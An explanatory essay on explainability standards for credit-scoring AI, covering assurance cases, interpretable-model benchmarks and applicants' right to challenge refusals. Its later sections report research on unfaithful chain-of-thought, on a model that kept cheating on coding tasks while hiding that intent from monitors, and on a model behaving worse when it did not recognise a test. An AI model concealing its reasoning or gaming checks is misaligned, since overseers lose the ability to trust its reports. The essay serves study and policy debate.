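For many AI systems, engineers do not yet accept explanations of the internal mechanism as proof of safety, so Bisconti and Galisai would rely on assurance cases. Safety engineers already use these, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists standards that promote them, including ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software.

AI is hard to test because the same system can give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want laboratories to repeat their measurements under controlled changes and report how much the results vary. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The provider should decide in advance which changes to the system trigger a new evaluation.

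They would keep explanations. They suggest that standards require an interface where operators can inspect the key variables behind a decision, override the output and record their own decisions. But the argument for safety would not depend on anyone understanding the whole model.

### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

The answer depends heavily on which interpretable model one has in mind. A points table or a linear model gives each input a fixed weight, so it may miss patterns such as a risk that rises sharply above a certain debt ratio. A generalised additive model replaces the weights with curves:

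result = constant + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years in the job) + f₄(income)

A final step converts the result into a probability. The bank could print each curve and read off what each input added to an applicant's result. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(missed payments, debt ratio), which can show that missed payments matter more when debt is high. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular model of this type.

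*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, compares such models with boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees and are hard to read. For loans it uses AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the tuned version of each model and includes only the best of three kinds of boosted trees. The last row shows prediction error, where lower is better.

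| Data | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card customers (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| German credit data (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (error) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 |

On the first two credit datasets, the EBM closes more than 90% of the gap between the linear model and boosted trees. Given 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer from Give Me Some Credit, it would rank 865 correctly, compared with 867 for the boosted trees and 841 for the linear model. The gap is wider on the German data, but results there vary by about 0.02 between data splits, so it may be due to chance.

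Other comparisons have had similar results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off for tabular data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that EBMs did at least as well as XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, on loans from the Lending Club platform.

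Older evidence for a trade-off may partly reflect older models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points. The table shows a similar gap between linear models and boosted trees (2.6 and 4.0 points on the first two datasets). A bank that switched from boosted trees to a simple points table might lose that much, but it could probably avoid most of the loss by using additive curves.

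The trade-off is real on the wing data, where the EBM's error is almost 50% higher than that of the boosted trees. One explanation is that loan outcomes are much noisier than physical measurements, since no model can predict from a loan application who will lose a job. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that many different models predict about equally well on noisy tabular data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that when there are many good models, at least one is more likely to be simple. Rudin accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that this may be less true of problems with little noise.

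Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of opaque model, could reopen the question. They learn from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, then make predictions for a bank's applicants by comparing them with its past loans, without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena ranking of 99 methods in which foundation models take the top places. Kumo-Tabular leads with an Elo rating, the measure used in chess, of 1,957, while the best boosted trees have 1,411, the best EBM 1,254 and the best linear model 988.

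An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues also measured the margins and found that, on average over 51 datasets, the best method's error was 21% lower than the EBM's and 17% lower than that of the best boosted trees. These averages cover many subjects besides credit, so they do not show how much a lender would gain. The per-dataset results in the table date from 2025, before most of the leading models existed, so a bank that relies on them to reject opaque models should rerun the comparison.

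### What would count as interpretable?

A rule requiring interpretable models would have to define them by more than the name of a method. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the surfaces explainable boosting machines learn for pairs of inputs can be too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple shape, and on six datasets the resulting models were nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairs. A standard could similarly limit the number of curves and their complexity, though someone would have to test which limits let a loan officer read the model.

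Even an interpretable model may not be easier to explain in practice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. The study also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

Rudin's strict rule is also hard to apply because it depends on "the same level of performance". On the German data, chance could decide whether the EBM counts as equal to boosted trees. The rule would need a margin, such as one AUC point, and a standard way to split the data. The company also has an incentive to try one weak interpretable model and report that it failed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification,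 the type of task that includes predicting default. A fair search therefore has to cover several methods, and some of the sparsest models take much longer to train.

The milder rule is easier to write as a clause: "The provider shall report the accuracy of at least three types of interpretable model, tested on the same data as the model it supplies." An assessor can check the report and rerun the comparison. Unlike the memo that AI Verify accepts, measured results would show how much accuracy the bank gains by using an opaque model.

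### Do explanations help people decide or object?

Grady's position assumes that post hoc explanations are useful, but in Haag's meta-analysis, adding them to an AI's predictions improved people's performance very little. Readable models have a similar problem. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at correcting an obvious mistake it made.

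The applicant has a different task, which is to find out whether the bank made a mistake and what she can do about it. An explanation that doesn't help a loan officer could still help her a lot, because she knows things about her own life that the officer doesn't.

Using fewer inputs reduces the chance that an applicant's data contains an error. Rudin notes that if people make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain at least one. In the Lending Club study, ten inputs predicted almost as well as 86. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 58% with 86 inputs (1 − 0.99⁸⁶) and 10% with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An applicant can also check ten facts about herself in a few minutes. These advantages come from using fewer inputs, so a bank could have them with an opaque model too.

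*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) confirms that the main reason for a lender's decision can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, so naming that reason remains difficult. A points table does not fully solve this, because the lender still has to compare the applicant's points with someone else's to say which input hurt her most. But the table lets her see the whole sum and make her own comparison.

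### Can tests alone serve someone who wants to challenge a refusal?

Suppose the bank has an excellent assurance case. Its main claim is that the model wrongly refuses at most 5% of creditworthy applicants, and tests on past loans support it. If 8,000 creditworthy people apply in a year, the bank can wrongly refuse 400 of them and the claim will still be true. The applicant may be one of the 400, but she could not learn that from the assurance case. The bank could not identify her through monitoring either, because it never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid.

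When a bank refuses someone a loan, a test on her own record could help her challenge the decision. If she says that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, the loan officer can correct the entry and rerun the model. If her score falls from 0.62 to below the bank's cutoff of 0.50, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own rule. Nobody has to understand the model's inner workings to run this test, but she needs some explanation before she can ask for it, because she has to know that the bank used her payment record and what the record contained.

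The EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, and an error rate for other people does not meet that requirement. An assurance case for a credit model would therefore need a claim about individual decisions, with evidence that officers can rerun them and that corrections work. Bisconti and Galisai's interface for operators would supply part of this, but it gives nothing directly to the applicant.

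### A language model's written reasoning

Suppose the bank replaces its four-input model with a large language model that processes the application, bank statements and a letter from the employer, then recommends a decision. The accuracy results for interpretable models no longer help much, because they concern tabular data and a points table cannot process a letter.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. For the applicant, the steps might read: "Three missed payments in two years. Debt is 45% of income. The risk is too high." These steps look like the explanation that developers of other models struggle to produce.

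The written steps can influence the answer, since the answer depends on the text before it. But the model also performs billions of calculations for each piece of text, and the steps may omit some of what affected the result. The text may therefore be what ISO/IEC TS 6254 calls a justification for the refusal without being a rationale, which would have to include something that affected the decision.

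In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was also longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence of its honesty.

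At the bank, a hint might be a note in the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Even if the note changed the recommendation, the written reasons could still be about missed payments and debt, without mentioning the note.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The same Claude model therefore looks poor in the planted-hint experiment and nearly perfect in this one. A standard that required "faithful reasoning" without naming the test would let a provider choose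 the test that gave the better result.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that simple hints are a misleading test, because a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints hard enough that the model had to work them out, the working almost always appeared in the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used 13 evaluations and found that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. These results are encouraging for detecting cheating or sabotage in complicated tasks, but less useful for loan decisions, where a prejudice about a postcode, like a simple hint, could affect the outcome without appearing in the text.

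Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written steps revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal calculations instead of its text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation correctly justified the answer, 95, but did not describe how the model had calculated it.

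This kind of work can therefore show that a particular stated reason is false, which tests of outputs often cannot. It can also check whether those tests are reliable. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more frequent, so an assurance case based only on the original tests would have understated the risk of such behaviour.

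The methods are much further from explaining every decision of a system in use. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which can differ from the original. Interpreting a trace of one short prompt could take a person hours, so a bank that issues thousands of refusals a month, each based on several pages of documents, could not attach such an analysis to every letter. This evidence is consistent with Bisconti and Galisai's judgement of February 2026 that engineers do not accept mechanistic explanations of many AI systems as proof of safety. Internal analysis can contribute to an assurance case, but a standard could not yet make it a general requirement for passing.

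### What the rules ask of language models and agents

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not require providers to explain individual outputs to the people they affect. Under its transparency chapter, providers document details such as the model's intended uses, design and training data for authorities and for companies that build on the model. Its safety chapter, for the most advanced models, relies mainly on evaluations, safeguards and incident reporting. It mentions "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

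The bank's software company could not rely on the code for its credit system. The AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight apply once a company turns a general-purpose model into a system for assessing creditworthiness, whatever technology the system uses. The company would have to enable the bank to interpret recommendations from a model that even its developer cannot fully explain.

Agents complicate explanation further because they act in several steps. The bank's agent might fetch a credit report, check the employer's details and send the refusal. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to record the tools a system used, the settings and the results, so that investigators can diagnose a failure. If the agent fetched the report of another person with the same name, investigators could find this cause of the refusal in the log without having to trust the agent's own account. But if the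 agent fetched the right documents and weighed them badly, the log would not show why.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its early work covered security, interoperability, and how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. This work can help establish which agent acted and on whose behalf, but it does not address why the agent made a decision.

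### Standardise now or wait?

An early standard can lock in a weak method. Suppose a committee had required saliency maps for image-recognition systems in 2017. A year later, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps hardly changed when the model's parameters were randomized. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Companies would have kept producing the maps until the committee revised the standard, and buyers would have taken them as proof of compliance.

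Introducing a test too early can also make the evidence it measures less reliable. If a standard set a maximum share of suspicious statements in a model's written reasoning, developers could comply most easily by training the model not to make them. The experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that the behaviour behind those statements could remain, and assessors would lose one of their best sources of information.

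Waiting also has drawbacks. Bisconti and Galisai warn that without standards, each provider has to devise its own proof, and assessors have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across providers. Experts told Dhaini and colleagues that vague rules invite "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Until standards exist, the provider chooses the method, the test cases and the threshold. A bad choice mostly harms refused applicants, who are the least able to detect it.

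Whether to wait depends on the requirement. Some requirements are unlikely to become obsolete because they don't name an explanation technique. For example, a bank should keep the inputs and model version for every decision, be able to rerun the decision with a corrected entry, and avoid telling applicants anything about the model that a rerun would disprove. Rudin's comparison with interpretable models is also unlikely to become obsolete, since newer models can be added without changing the clause. If the bank used a language model, it would have to rerun each case several times and report how often the recommendation changed.

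It is too early to set a pass mark for tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. A technical specification would suit these tests better than a harmonised standard, because the committee has to review it within three years and competing specifications can coexist. The committee could use it to describe the experiments with hints and reversed questions, and to ask providers for the results of both. Until a pass mark can be set, a clause could forbid providers from presenting a model's written reasoning as the reason for a decision unless their tests support that claim. Some providers would then show applicants less text, which would be a loss if the text was accurate.

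Standards drafters have little time to wait for the science to be settled. ISO's development tracks run from 18 to 36 months, so a project started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2030, after the AI Act's duties for credit models begin in December 2027.
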